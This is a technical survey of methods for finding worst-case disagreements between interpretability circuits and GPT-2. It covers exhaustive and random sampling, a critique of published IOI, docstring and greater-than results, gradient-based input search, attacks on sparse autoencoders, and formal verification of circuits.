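Enumeration also needs a finite list of inputs. Somani ran all 128 possible inputs for each of two small tasks, and points out that simple enumeration is enough to compare discrete choices on those tasks and on the larger domain of 1,280 prompts. It can't prove a claim about every small change to a vector inside the network, because there are infinitely many such changes.

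### Repeated prompts

Random draws from a small grid often produce the same prompt twice. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give two lists of the ten worst greater-than pairs. The mixed list contains only seven different pairs, and the matched list only five. One matched pair, about an accord that began in 1520, appears three times. Removing repeats first would have left room for other failures.

Repeats also make a search look broader than it was. With 840 possible patch prompts for greater-than, 1,000 random draws produce about 585 different ones on average, so the million mixed pairs include fewer than 600,000 different pairs. The matched search made a million draws from at most 81,480 pairs, so it drew each pair at least 12 times on average. If the draws were uniform over the grid that Hanna and colleagues describe, they would miss less than one pair on average, and the largest matched gap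 in the sample is probably the largest in the whole grid. Testing every pair once would have found the largest gap for certain, with about a twelfth as many evaluations.

The percentile bound still holds when independent draws from a finite grid happen to repeat, but copying prompts to enlarge a dataset invalidates it. One of Somani's early datasets had 128 rows but only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times. The largest gap among 128 independent draws is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 99.9% confidence, but with 16 draws the confidence is only 56%.

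## What the search found in the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits

On matched pairs, the greater-than circuit stayed close to the full model throughout. The IOI circuit was close on most pairs but very far off on a few, and the docstring circuit was often far off. The table gives the KL divergences uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured, using a million pairs for each row.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
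|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a gap of g would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of e^−g. Under this assumption, the IOI circuit gives the model's answer a probability of about 66% on the median matched pair, 8% at the 99th percentile, 2% at the 99.9th and about 1 in 6,800 at the maximum. The docstring circuit gives it only 33% on the median pair and 1% at the 99th percentile.

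The matched averages are close to those that Conmy and colleagues had found on much smaller samples. Only the matched rows combine a tolerable average with a bad tail, and only IOI does so clearly, with a worst gap 15 times the mean. On mixed pairs, the worst IOI gap is less than three times the mean, and the mean of 5.15 is alarming even without a search for worst cases. There are also good reasons, discussed below, to distrust the mixed figures.

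### The IOI circuit repeats the giver's name

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the ten worst matched pairs from a sample. In all ten, the model predicts the right name, while the circuit repeats the giver's name. Three are below, with logits in parentheses.

| Clean sentence | Gap | Model's top two tokens | Circuit's top two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house. Jacob gave a necklace to | 7.07 | Stephen (17.77), the (14.43) | Jacob (20.96), the (14.43) |
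| Then, Brandon and Rachel had a lot of fun at the garden. Rachel gave a kiss to | 6.25 | Brandon (18.37), Rachel (16.05) | Rachel (21.39), the (15.49) |
| Then, Richard and Erin had a lot of fun at the store. Erin gave a ring to | 5.63 | Richard (17.33), the (14.18) | Erin (20.11), the (14.36) |

In the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the model correctly makes "Stephen" 28 times as probable as its second choice, while the circuit makes "Jacob" almost 700 times as probable as its second choice. The circuit's strong preference for the wrong name looks like a failure of the step that suppresses the repeated name. If the circuit had only lost the information about who gave and who received, it would give the two names similar probabilities.

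The paper describes these failures as either repeating the giver's name or taking a name from the patch sentence. All the listed cases are repeats, although in three of them the giver's name also occurs in the patch sentence. The example with Brandon and Rachel in the garden has a patch sentence about Rebecca, Gregory and Aaron, so a shared name can't explain every case.

All the listed IOI sentences name the receiver first. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers systematically less of the model's logit difference on such sentences than on those that name the giver first. The failure rates might therefore be lower on a set of prompts that includes both orders.

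### Are romantic objects the cause?

The most quoted pattern in the study is that the IOI circuit does worst when the sentence mentions a romantic object ("kiss" or "necklace"). The authors suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active in romantic ones. To support the pattern, they grouped their mixed pairs by the object and place in the clean sentence, and also compared objects and places between the clean and patch sentences. Sentences with a kiss or a necklace had especially high maxima and top percentiles. The circuit also did badly on some other objects and combinations of object and place.

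The prompts use only eight objects, so a quarter of all sentences mention a kiss or a necklace. Seven of the ten worst matched pairs do. If the object made no difference, only about one in 285 such lists would have seven or more, so this is fairly good evidence that the object matters. The paper reports that the pattern was even more apparent in earlier versions of the experiment, which used a fixed patch input.

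The evidence from the mixed list is much weaker. Six of its ten pairs contain a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same clean sentence, about Erica and Justin. Of the list's six different clean sentences, three mention a kiss or a necklace and three mention a basketball. At least three would mention a kiss or a necklace by chance 17% of the time.

Romance is also a doubtful description of what the bad objects share. A ring is at least as romantic as a necklace, yet it appears once in the matched list and never in the mixed one, while a basketball appears twice in the matched list and four times in the mixed one. With only eight objects, many descriptions would fit the worst two or three. Sentences about roses, weddings or love letters would test the idea better than more samples from the same grid.

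The names may matter as much as the objects, but the paper's analysis grouped the prompts only by object and place. Rachel is the giver in four of the ten worst matched pairs. The grid has around 90 names, and the chance that some name would be the giver four times in ten random sentences is below 1 in 3,000. Because the pattern was found in the same list it describes, it needs to be tested on a fresh sample, which would be easy to do.

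Later work supports the broader claim that the circuit leaves out something that depends on the object. Zhang and colleagues added attention heads to the IOI circuit until it reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes. They then replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with values from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, and the circuit went back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. They don't claim to know which property of the object is responsible. In their cases, the model wrongly chose the giver and the original circuit chose correctly, which is the reverse of the cases in the worst-case lists.

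### The docstring circuit loses the answer

The worst matched pair listed for the docstring task has this clean input:

```
def date(self, options, result, context, user, tag, error):
    """bench round model

    :param context: input sense
    :param user: album second
    :param
```

The answer is "tag", which the model makes about 200 times as probable as its second prediction, "tags". The circuit ranks "result" first, followed by "error" and a colon, and the gap is 8.73. Both "result" and "error" are arguments of the function, and they also appear in the definition in the patch input, which replaces only the three middle arguments.

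In another pair, the definition lists "file, server, values" and the docstring has already described "file" and "server". The model predicts "values". The circuit's top two predictions are "server" and "file", with a gap of 7.64. In six of the ten listed pairs, the circuit fails this way, repeating an argument that the docstring has already covered. In two more, it predicts a different wrong argument from the definition.

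These errors seem to resemble the IOI failures less than the size of the gaps suggests. On "tag", the circuit fails to predict the right answer but doesn't strongly favor a wrong one, since its first choice is only about four times as probable as its second. This fits the circuit's poor average performance, because a circuit that does poorly on the median pair will also do very badly on some others.

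Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness with another measure. They defined the circuit as eight heads instead of 37 edges and checked which of 14 candidate arguments it ranked highest. Under mean ablation, it agreed with the model on 77.1% of the prompts the model got right. Under resample ablation, with new argument names in both the definition and the docstring, agreement fell to 47.2%, so a researcher would need only a handful of prompts to find a failure.

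### The greater-than circuit holds up

The greater-than circuit's worst matched gap was 0.60, probably the largest in the grid, but the circuit did not fail badly. On all ten listed pairs, its three most likely answers were years after the start year.

The remaining difference is in how the model and the circuit distribute probability among valid end years. The five different pairs in the list all have start years ending in 20 or 80. After 1520, the model's top three predictions are "30", "25" and "40", while the circuit's are "21", "23" and "22". For "The flights lasted from the year 1680 to 16", both rank "90" first, but the model makes it 6.5 times as probable as the runner-up and the circuit only 1.35 times. The model seems to favor round end years for wars or voyages that began in round years, and the circuit only partly reproduces this preference.

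The model's second choice for 1680 is "80", which is a mistake because it is not later than the start year. The circuit's top three choices do not include "80".

The greater-than result also shows why the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of severity. The worst matched gap lies 8.5 standard deviations above the mean only because the gaps are so small and similar. The worst mixed IOI gap is 24 times as large but lies 5.6 standard deviations above its mean.

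### Mixed pairs bring in the patch input

On mixed pairs, the circuits' wrong answers often come from the patch input. The largest IOI gap, 14.64, belongs to this pair:

- Clean: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to"
- Patch: "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to"

The model gives "Tiffany" over 200 times the probability of any other token. The circuit's top three predictions are "them", "the" and "Daniel". "Them" is a natural ending for the patch sentence, where Daniel could well be giving a drink to both Samuel and Adam. It is also the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst pairs. Enough information from the patch sentence seems to reach the output through edges outside the circuit to override what the circuit computes.

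The same pattern is stronger in the docstring list. Seven of its ten pairs use the same patch input, whose definition begins "def image(self, key, file, filename, files, line, expected)". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", which doesn't occur in the clean input. For example, when a function's next argument is "order", the circuit makes "file" about 12 times as probable as its second prediction, "filename".

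The list supports the conclusion that one patch input with a "file" parameter disrupts the circuit, but not the paper's broader conclusion that such patch inputs do so in general. The search combined every patch input with 1,000 clean ones, so a single bad patch input had 1,000 chances to enter the list. This one contains "file", "filename" and "files", any or all of which could be responsible. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report in an appendix that they could not statistically confirm any explanation for the docstring failures.

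The paper's explanation for the greater-than result could have been predicted. The worst mixed pairs have a late start year, such as 1694, which allows only a few valid answers. The patch input always has a start year ending in 01, which allows almost all answers. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years, the two outputs differ most when the clean year is late. Grouping the pairs by start year confirmed that the gaps were largest for late years and smallest for early ones.

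This explanation has two problems. In matched pairs, the patch input also ends in 01, so the same contrast exists, yet the worst matched pairs start in years ending in 20 and 80. The explanation also can't produce gaps as large as those reported. There are 5 valid answers after 1694 and 98 after 1601. If the circuit ignored the clean sentence and gave the output for the patch sentence, with probability spread evenly over the valid answers, the gap would be ln(98/5), or 2.98, but the reported gap is 5.31. Even for a start year ending in 98, which has a single valid answer, the gap would be only ln 98, or 4.58.

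### Losses that do not fit the printed logits

The authors first computed the divergence for all one million mixed pairs. They then reran the model and the circuit on the ten pairs with the highest divergence to get the top three tokens and their logits. The divergences and logits should be consistent with each other, but a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows that several of them cannot be.

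The clearest case is the tenth IOI pair, whose clean sentence is about Erica and Justin and whose reported divergence is 13.35. The model makes "Erica" about 120 times as probable as any other token, so nearly all of the divergence has to come from that name. The circuit would have to give "Erica" a probability of about e^−13.35, or 1 in 630,000. But "Erica" is also the circuit's most likely token, so the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would then add up to at most 8% instead of 100%. In the circuit's printed logits, "Erica" is 3.5 times as probable as the runner-up, so a divergence of around 1 is more likely.

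The same argument rules out two other IOI divergences, 13.50 on a pair where the circuit's top token, "Allison", is correct, and 14.03 on a pair where the correct name, "Tiffany", is the circuit's third choice. It also rules out two docstring divergences, 12.07 on a pair where the correct answer, "port", is the circuit's top token, and 11.44 on a pair where the correct answer, "node", is its third choice.

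For greater-than, the mismatch affects the entire list. In all ten pairs the model and the circuit have the same first choice, yet every reported divergence is above 5. Take "The raids lasted from the year 1788 to 17", with a patch sentence about an expedition that began in 1701:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 89 (28.32) | 90 (27.60) | 99 (27.38) |
| Circuit | 89 (28.30) | 90 (27.61) | 93 (27.17) |

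The reported divergence is 5.13, which means the model's likely answers are typically about 170 times less probable under the circuit. But the logits for "89" and "90" are almost identical in the two runs. Their probabilities could drop that far only if nearly a thousand other tokens were as likely as the circuit's third choice, and there are just 100 two-digit numbers. The circuit could have given very low probability to other years that the model favors, but nothing in the printed logits suggests it did.

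The paper doesn't mention the mismatch, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso have not replaced the version they posted on 21 July 2024. The cause may be an indexing error that attached losses to the wrong pairs of sentences. If the error affected only the lists, the summary figures for mixed pairs would still be correct. But if the program compared the model's output on one clean sentence with the circuit's output on another, the summary figures would also be wrong, with every average inflated and late start years looking especially bad. The paper gives no way to tell these possibilities apart, but the code is public, so rerunning the 30 listed pairs would probably settle the question.

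If the second run was correct, the printed tokens show that the IOI circuit's top token is wrong on eight of its ten mixed pairs and the docstring circuit's is wrong on nine. They also show that the greater-than circuit's top token matches the model's on all ten, so the mixed results may not be evidence against that circuit.

None of the listed matched pairs contains this contradiction. In the IOI and docstring lists, the circuit's top three tokens never include the right answer, which is consistent with a large divergence. The greater-than divergences are small, as expected from the logits. Conclusions about the three circuits should therefore rest on the matched pairs.

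The matched results have smaller flaws. The text puts the worst docstring gap 9.97 standard deviations above the mean, but 9.97 is the gap itself, and the summary table gives the correct distance, 9.19. The lists of worst pairs also omit the maxima in that table. The IOI list begins at 7.07 instead of 8.83, and the docstring list at 8.73 instead of 9.97.

The lists probably come from a smaller sample than the table. A million matched docstring pairs should include about 100 with a gap above the 99.99th percentile, which is 7.33, but only five of the ten listed pairs exceed it. For greater-than, a million draws would have produced the worst pair about 12 times, enough to fill the list, but it appears only twice. A sample about a tenth as large would explain both results. The listed pairs would then be real failures, but not the worst ones found. Nobody has published the sentence that produced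 the IOI gap of 8.83.

The matched and mixed IOI pairs in the lists also differ in wording. Every matched sentence says that the two people "had a lot of fun at" a place, and every mixed one says that they "went to" it. Either each search used its own template, or the worst cases in each list happened to share one. If the searches used different templates, some of the increase in the mean from 0.59 to 5.15 could come from the wording rather than the changed places and objects. The wording might also help explain why the circuit repeats the giver in one list and answers "them" in the other, even though both lists use patch sentences with three different names.

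### Later tests of the same circuits

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check of the IOI result on mixed pairs. In their resample ablation, the patch sentence kept the template but could change the names, place and object. Among prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, the circuit and the model ranked the same name higher on 91.2%. On the rest, about one in 11, the circuit ranked the giver higher, which is the failure in the matched list. The test kept all the MLPs running, ablated whole heads instead of single edges, and compared only the two names, so it can't confirm a mean divergence of 5.15. It does confirm that the circuit fails on a noticeable share of ordinary sentences.

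*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which Garriga-Alonso co-wrote, compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 randomly drawn circuits, among other tests. The four circuits that researchers had found by hand, including the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits, met the criteria to varying degrees. A circuit can easily beat random ones and still fail on particular inputs, so this result is compatible with the findings of the worst-case search but doesn't directly test them.

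Nobody seems to have repeated the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite it as evidence that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs, but they ran no such test on that circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso presented the study at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and planned to use worst-case measures when discovering circuits. Uit de Bos's page at the research organization FAR AI lists no later paper.

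## Optimizing inputs with gradients and local edits

Random sampling draws each pair independently, even after finding one with a gap of 7. An optimizer starts from one pair and repeatedly makes small edits that increase the gap. This could find failures that are far too rare to find by sampling, but it can't show how common they are.

No published study appears to have directly optimized inputs to make a language-model circuit and its full model disagree. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a method that locates a circuit and then optimizes inputs to make the model give wrong answers, not to make it disagree with the circuit. The procedures below adapt methods from related problems and are untested on this one.

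### Changing one field at a time

The simplest optimizer is hill climbing over the fields of a template. For an IOI sentence with a fixed patch input, the fields are the receiver, the giver, the place and the object. The program tries every allowed value of one field while holding the others fixed, and keeps the value that gives the largest gap. It then does the same for the next field, and stops when a full sweep changes nothing.

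With 87 names, eight places and eight objects, a sweep tests 85 + 85 + 7 + 7 = 184 alternatives. For matched pairs, the three names in the patch sentence are also fields, with 84 alternatives each. Any change of place or object applies to both sentences, so it adds no further alternatives. A sweep then tests 184 + 3 × 84 = 436 of the 305 billion pairs in the domain.

When the climb stops, no change to a single field can raise the gap, but changing two fields at once still might. Suppose the gap is 2 for the current sentence, 1.5 with a necklace as the object, 1.8 with Rachel as the giver, and 7 with both. The climb never reaches 7 from there, because either change alone lowers the gap. Starting from many different pairs helps, as does testing some fields jointly. Trying every combination of giver and receiver takes 87 × 86 = 7,482 evaluations.

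A sweep also gives the gap for each of the eight objects in an otherwise identical sentence. This would test more cleanly whether kisses and necklaces cause the IOI failures than grouping random pairs by object, because the names in those pairs also vary.

The closest precedent, from psycholinguistics, is *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022), which searched for sentences on which two language models disagree. The search started from a natural eight-word sentence and replaced one word at a time, choosing from up to 29,157 words. Each replacement had to lower the sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. The search stopped after eight failed attempts in a row.

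Results depended on the starting sentence, so the study used 100 starts for each pair of models and kept the ten that produced the strongest disagreement. On random pairs of natural sentences, the nine models in the study mostly preferred the same sentence, and their differences became clear only on pairs chosen to make them disagree. A circuit and its full model may also behave alike on random inputs and differ on optimized ones, but disagreements could be harder to find because the two share most of their computation.

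### Using gradients to choose tokens

Hill climbing becomes slow when a field can hold any token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so ten free positions allow about 500,000 single-token edits. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which researchers developed in 2023 to find text that bypasses a model's safety training, uses a gradient to decide which edits to test. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it, GCG starts from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length, shortlists promising replacements for each token, runs the model on them and keeps the best.

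The gradient exists because a token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's usual input vector, and multiplication, unlike looking up a row in a table, has a derivative. Let g(i, v) be the derivative of the gap with respect to the entry for token v at position i. Replacing token a with token b at that position then changes the gap by roughly

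g(i, b) − g(i, a).

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position. Adapted to the gap, the search has these steps:

1. Run the model on the patch input and store its components' outputs. Run the full model and the ablated model on the clean input, and compute the gap.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap with respect to the clean input's one-hot vectors, through both the full run and the ablated run.
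3. At each position that may change, shortlist the k allowed tokens with the highest estimated increase.
4. Draw a batch of candidates, each of which replaces one token with a shortlisted one. Run the full model and the ablated model on each candidate to get its exact gap.
5. Discard candidates that fail the task checks described below. If the best remaining candidate has a larger gap than the current input, adopt it.
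6. Repeat from the second step until the budget runs out, then restart from another input.

The gradient has to pass through both runs because the clean input affects both outputs. If p and q are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to a token, a small edit changes the KL divergence by approximately

Σ ln(p/q) Δp − Σ (p/q) Δq,

where the sums run over the vocabulary. Code that treats the model's output as a constant loses the first sum, so its shortlist can miss edits that move the model while the circuit stays put.

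The ablation can also introduce an error in the gradient. A program can ablate an edge by subtracting its contribution, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do. If the program treats that contribution as a constant, the gap is still correct, but the gradient includes effects along edges that the ablation is supposed to cut.

The estimates are rough, so the fourth step computes exact gaps. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) examined these estimates in a search for prompts that strongly activate single features in Gemma 2 2B. High-ranked tokens were hardly more common than low-ranked ones among the shortlisted replacements that helped, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Repeated runs from the same prompt often reached very different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation found in a text dataset. Starting from model-generated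 text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

For the gap, a sample can supply the starting points. A researcher could draw 1,000 pairs and climb from the ten worst.

The search can keep the patch input fixed or edit it too. The model's output on the clean input doesn't depend on the patch input, so editing only the patch input changes only the second sum in the formula above. The program can alternate between editing the clean input and the patch input. All edits must keep the number of tokens the same, because resample ablation copies values position by position.

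Searching over both the clean and patch inputs may find an unusual patch input that disrupts the circuit on almost any clean input, as one seems to do for the docstring circuit. Rerunning the final clean input with 100 fresh patch inputs would reveal this and take little compute. The search could also maximize the average gap over several patch inputs. With eight patch inputs, each clean candidate needs one full run and eight ablated runs instead of one of each, so the search takes about 4.5 times as much compute.

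### Keeping the prompts inside the task

An unconstrained token search tends to produce gibberish. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) used GCG to find prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as a given prompt, measured by KL divergence. Many of the results were unreadable mixtures of word fragments and scripts. A circuit's failure on such a string would be weak evidence about how it handles indirect objects.

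The most reliable constraint is a list of allowed tokens for each slot, so that only names can replace names and only suitable nouns can replace the object. If the lists are short, the gradient is unnecessary. Even with the much longer lists in the MIB benchmark, an exact sweep over the clean sentence tests only 892 alternatives. Gradients become useful when the object can be any noun, or when the search can add an unrestricted sentence before the template.

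For free text, researchers often add a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of improbable prompts. The search then maximizes

gap − λ × (average of −ln P(token | preceding tokens)),

where P is a language model's probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has a cost. In the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, the search with a penalty did worse than the same search without one on about 70% of 100 prompts. It did produce fewer strange tokens. Cardoso and colleagues also found that stronger penalties hindered GCG.

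A high probability under a language model doesn't guarantee natural text either. Golan and colleagues required each optimized sentence to be at least as probable as the original under one of the two models. Human participants still preferred the original sentences, even when that model was one of the strongest in the study. I would therefore use a fluency penalty to guide the search, but have a person read any prompt before counting it as an ordinary instance of the task.

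The program should also check that the full model still solves the task, because an edit can preserve the grammar and still make the model fail. Wang and colleagues wrote IOI prompts by hand that repeat both the giver's and the receiver's names, and GPT-2 small preferred the giver 23% of the time. They left the circuit's behavior on these prompts to future work.

For IOI, the check could require the full model to rank the receiver above every other token, perhaps by a minimum margin. This rules out near ties and prompts on which the model is doing something other than IOI. But it also excludes the model's mistakes, which the IOI circuit is known to reproduce poorly. A separate search could look for those by requiring the model to rank the giver above the receiver.

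### What a fair comparison with sampling requires

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for a different objective, recovering an unknown input from a model's output. Their search ran for 700 iterations and tested 700 candidates in each, using the 128 highest-ranked tokens. Including one extra run per iteration for the gradient, the search took 490,700 forward passes.

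A gap search needs a full run and an ablated run for each candidate, so the same configuration would take 981,400 forward passes. The 700 gradient computations also need backward passes, but these add less than 0.3% to the compute even if each takes as much as two forward passes. The million crossed pairs of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso need 1,002,000 forward passes (2,000 full runs and a million ablated ones). One GCG search therefore takes about as much compute as their entire sample for one task, and it produces a single pair.

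On a small grid, exhaustive search is better than GCG. Running the full model and the circuit on all 478,848 clean sentences from one IOI template, with a single patch input, takes 957,696 forward passes. This uses slightly less compute than the GCG search and is certain to find the largest disagreement on the grid.

On larger domains, the comparison depends on how rare the failures are. Let q be the share of pairs whose gap exceeds some threshold, and let c be the number of forward passes per random pair. Let R be the number of passes per climb and s the probability that a climb ends above the threshold. With a total budget of T passes, the chances of at least one success are

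- 1 − (1 − q)^(T/c) for random sampling, and
- 1 − (1 − s)^(T/R) for repeated climbs.

Climbing is the better use of the budget if s > 1 − (1 − q)^(R/c).

An independent random pair takes three passes (one model run on each input, plus the ablated run). A sweep over a matched IOI pair takes 886 passes, because each change of place or object takes three and each change of name takes two. If a climb needs five sweeps, it takes 4,430 passes. The table shows how often a climb would have to succeed to match random sampling.

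| Share of pairs above the threshold | Field-by-field climb, 4,430 passes | GCG search, 981,400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.7% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 27.9% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0015% | 0.33% |

Nobody has measured s for any circuit. A researcher could estimate it on a domain small enough to enumerate, such as the 81,480 matched greater-than pairs, by counting how many climbs reach the known maximum. The estimate might not hold for a larger domain, but a method that usually fails on the small domain would be a poor choice for the larger one.

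The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same domain, pairing rule, measure and task checks. The optimizer's budget should include failed starts and tuning runs. Because one lucky start can decide the result, both methods need several repetitions at the full budget.

GCG may not be the best optimizer to compare. Skapars and colleagues tested how well it could recover random inputs of up to ten tokens from a small language model's logits for one output token. GCG recovered 11.8% of the inputs exactly, while their own method, SODA, recovered 79.5%. SODA gives each position a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and regularly checks the prompt made of the highest-weighted tokens. GCG's disadvantage might be smaller in a gap search, which can succeed by finding any of many bad pairs rather than one exact input.

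### Attacks on replacement networks

The closest published evidence on optimized attacks concerns replacement networks such as sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at one layer, and transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Both represent the model's state with a small number of active features, and researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded.

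The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and chose an ambiguous target word in each. They paraphrased each sentence at three levels, from mildest to strongest: replacing one word before the target with a synonym, replacing all the content words before it with synonyms, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. For every paraphrase, they recorded the model's internal vector at the target word. The range of each coordinate across these vectors defined a box. They then searched the box for a vector that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible, using projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and moves any point that leaves the box back inside.

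The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the top 20 features before and after the attack, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two. The overlap is 1 before the attack, and a value of 0.33 means that about 10 of the 20 features remain. Each cell shows the average over layers, with the worst layer in parentheses.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
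|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
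| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

A stronger attack could push these values lower. But the vectors it finds may not correspond to any sentence, because a point in the box can combine coordinates from different paraphrases. In the paper's main example, about someone who wants to "culture a sample", the attack removes all four biology-related features from the top eight. The changed features come from an optimized point in the box, not from running the model on a reworded sentence, although the paper presents the change as the effect of a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone".

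The features may also change because the underlying model's behavior changes. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-token prediction flips on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and in those cases a faithful replacement network might well show different features. The feature overlap compares the replacement network with itself on two inputs, so it can't distinguish such a change from a disagreement between the network and the model.

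Another of their attacks is closer to a gap search. It uses the same gradient method to maximize the largest coordinate difference between the replacement network's output and the vector it should reproduce, both computed at the same point. For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the median difference it found rose from 0.055 with one synonym to 0.187 with full rephrasing. Each difference found is a lower bound on the true maximum within its box, and the paper also computes certified upper bounds.

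## Proving a limit on the disagreement with verifiers and solvers

Failing to find a bad input doesn't show that none exists. Suppose an optimizer spends a week searching for inputs that increase the gap between a circuit and its full model, and the largest gap it finds is 1.4. The worst gap in the domain is at least 1.4, but it could be 1.5 or 15. A verifier computes an upper bound, which is a value that the gap can't exceed on any input in the domain. If that bound is 1.9, the worst gap lies between 1.4 and 1.9.

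The two bounds may be far apart because the attack is weak, the verifier overestimates, or both. On a small finite domain, such as the 81,480 matched greater-than pairs, running every input makes the bounds equal, so a verifier is unnecessary. Verifiers become useful when the domain is continuous or too large to enumerate.

### How a verifier bounds the gap

The researcher chooses a tolerance and asks the verifier whether the gap exceeds it anywhere in the domain. Repeating this with other tolerances gives the smallest limit the verifier can prove.

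Many networks use ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero. An exact answer is possible in principle for these networks, because each ReLU is linear on either side of zero and a program could check every combination of sides separately. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Practical verifiers therefore start with a quick overestimate and refine it where necessary.

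A small example shows both steps. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the model have two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). The model outputs a − b. The circuit keeps a and sets b to zero, so it outputs a. The gap between the two outputs is therefore b, which is at most 0.5.

A verifier that bounds one neuron at a time finds that a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. The model's output then lies between −0.5 and 1 and the circuit's between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1.5. This limit is valid but three times too high, because the calculation allows a to be 0 in the model and 1 in the circuit at the same time. If the verifier splits the domain at x = 0 and x = 0.5, both neurons are linear in each of the three pieces. The gap is 0 in the first two pieces and x − 0.5 in the third, which gives the exact limit of 0.5.

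Without the splits, the verifier couldn't prove that the gap stays below 0.6. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls such a result a false alarm, because the overestimated outputs violate the property but the real ones don't. A counterexample counts only if running the network on it shows that the gap is too large.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting, took first place. Bugs in a verifier can invalidate its proofs, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The scoring deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers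 assume exact arithmetic but the network runs with rounded numbers. If the disagreement on an input is very close to the limit, the input can pass with one kind of arithmetic and fail with the other.

### Joining the model and the circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses α,β-CROWN to certify circuits in image networks. The domain contains every image whose pixel values all lie within r of the corresponding values in one of a few chosen images. The tolerance is δ.

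A circuit is input-robust if it stays close to the model throughout the region while the replacement values remain fixed. Writing C₀ for the circuit with fixed replacement values, the condition is

|C₀(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

A circuit is patching-robust if it stays close to the model on the chosen images themselves while the replacement values come from any image in the region:

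|C(x, z) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every chosen image x and every z in the region.

Input robustness must hold for all clean inputs in the region, and patching robustness for all patch inputs. A circuit can satisfy either condition without the other.

Verifiers usually check a property of one network, whereas these conditions compare two. The competition's standard format could not even express a property of several networks until its 2026 version. The researchers therefore build a single network that contains both:

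1. Make two copies of the model.
2. In the second copy, fix the output of every component outside the circuit at its replacement value.
3. Connect both copies to the same input. For a task with ten classes, the joint network has 20 outputs, ten from the model and ten from the circuit.
4. Ask the verifier whether the two logits for the correct class can differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

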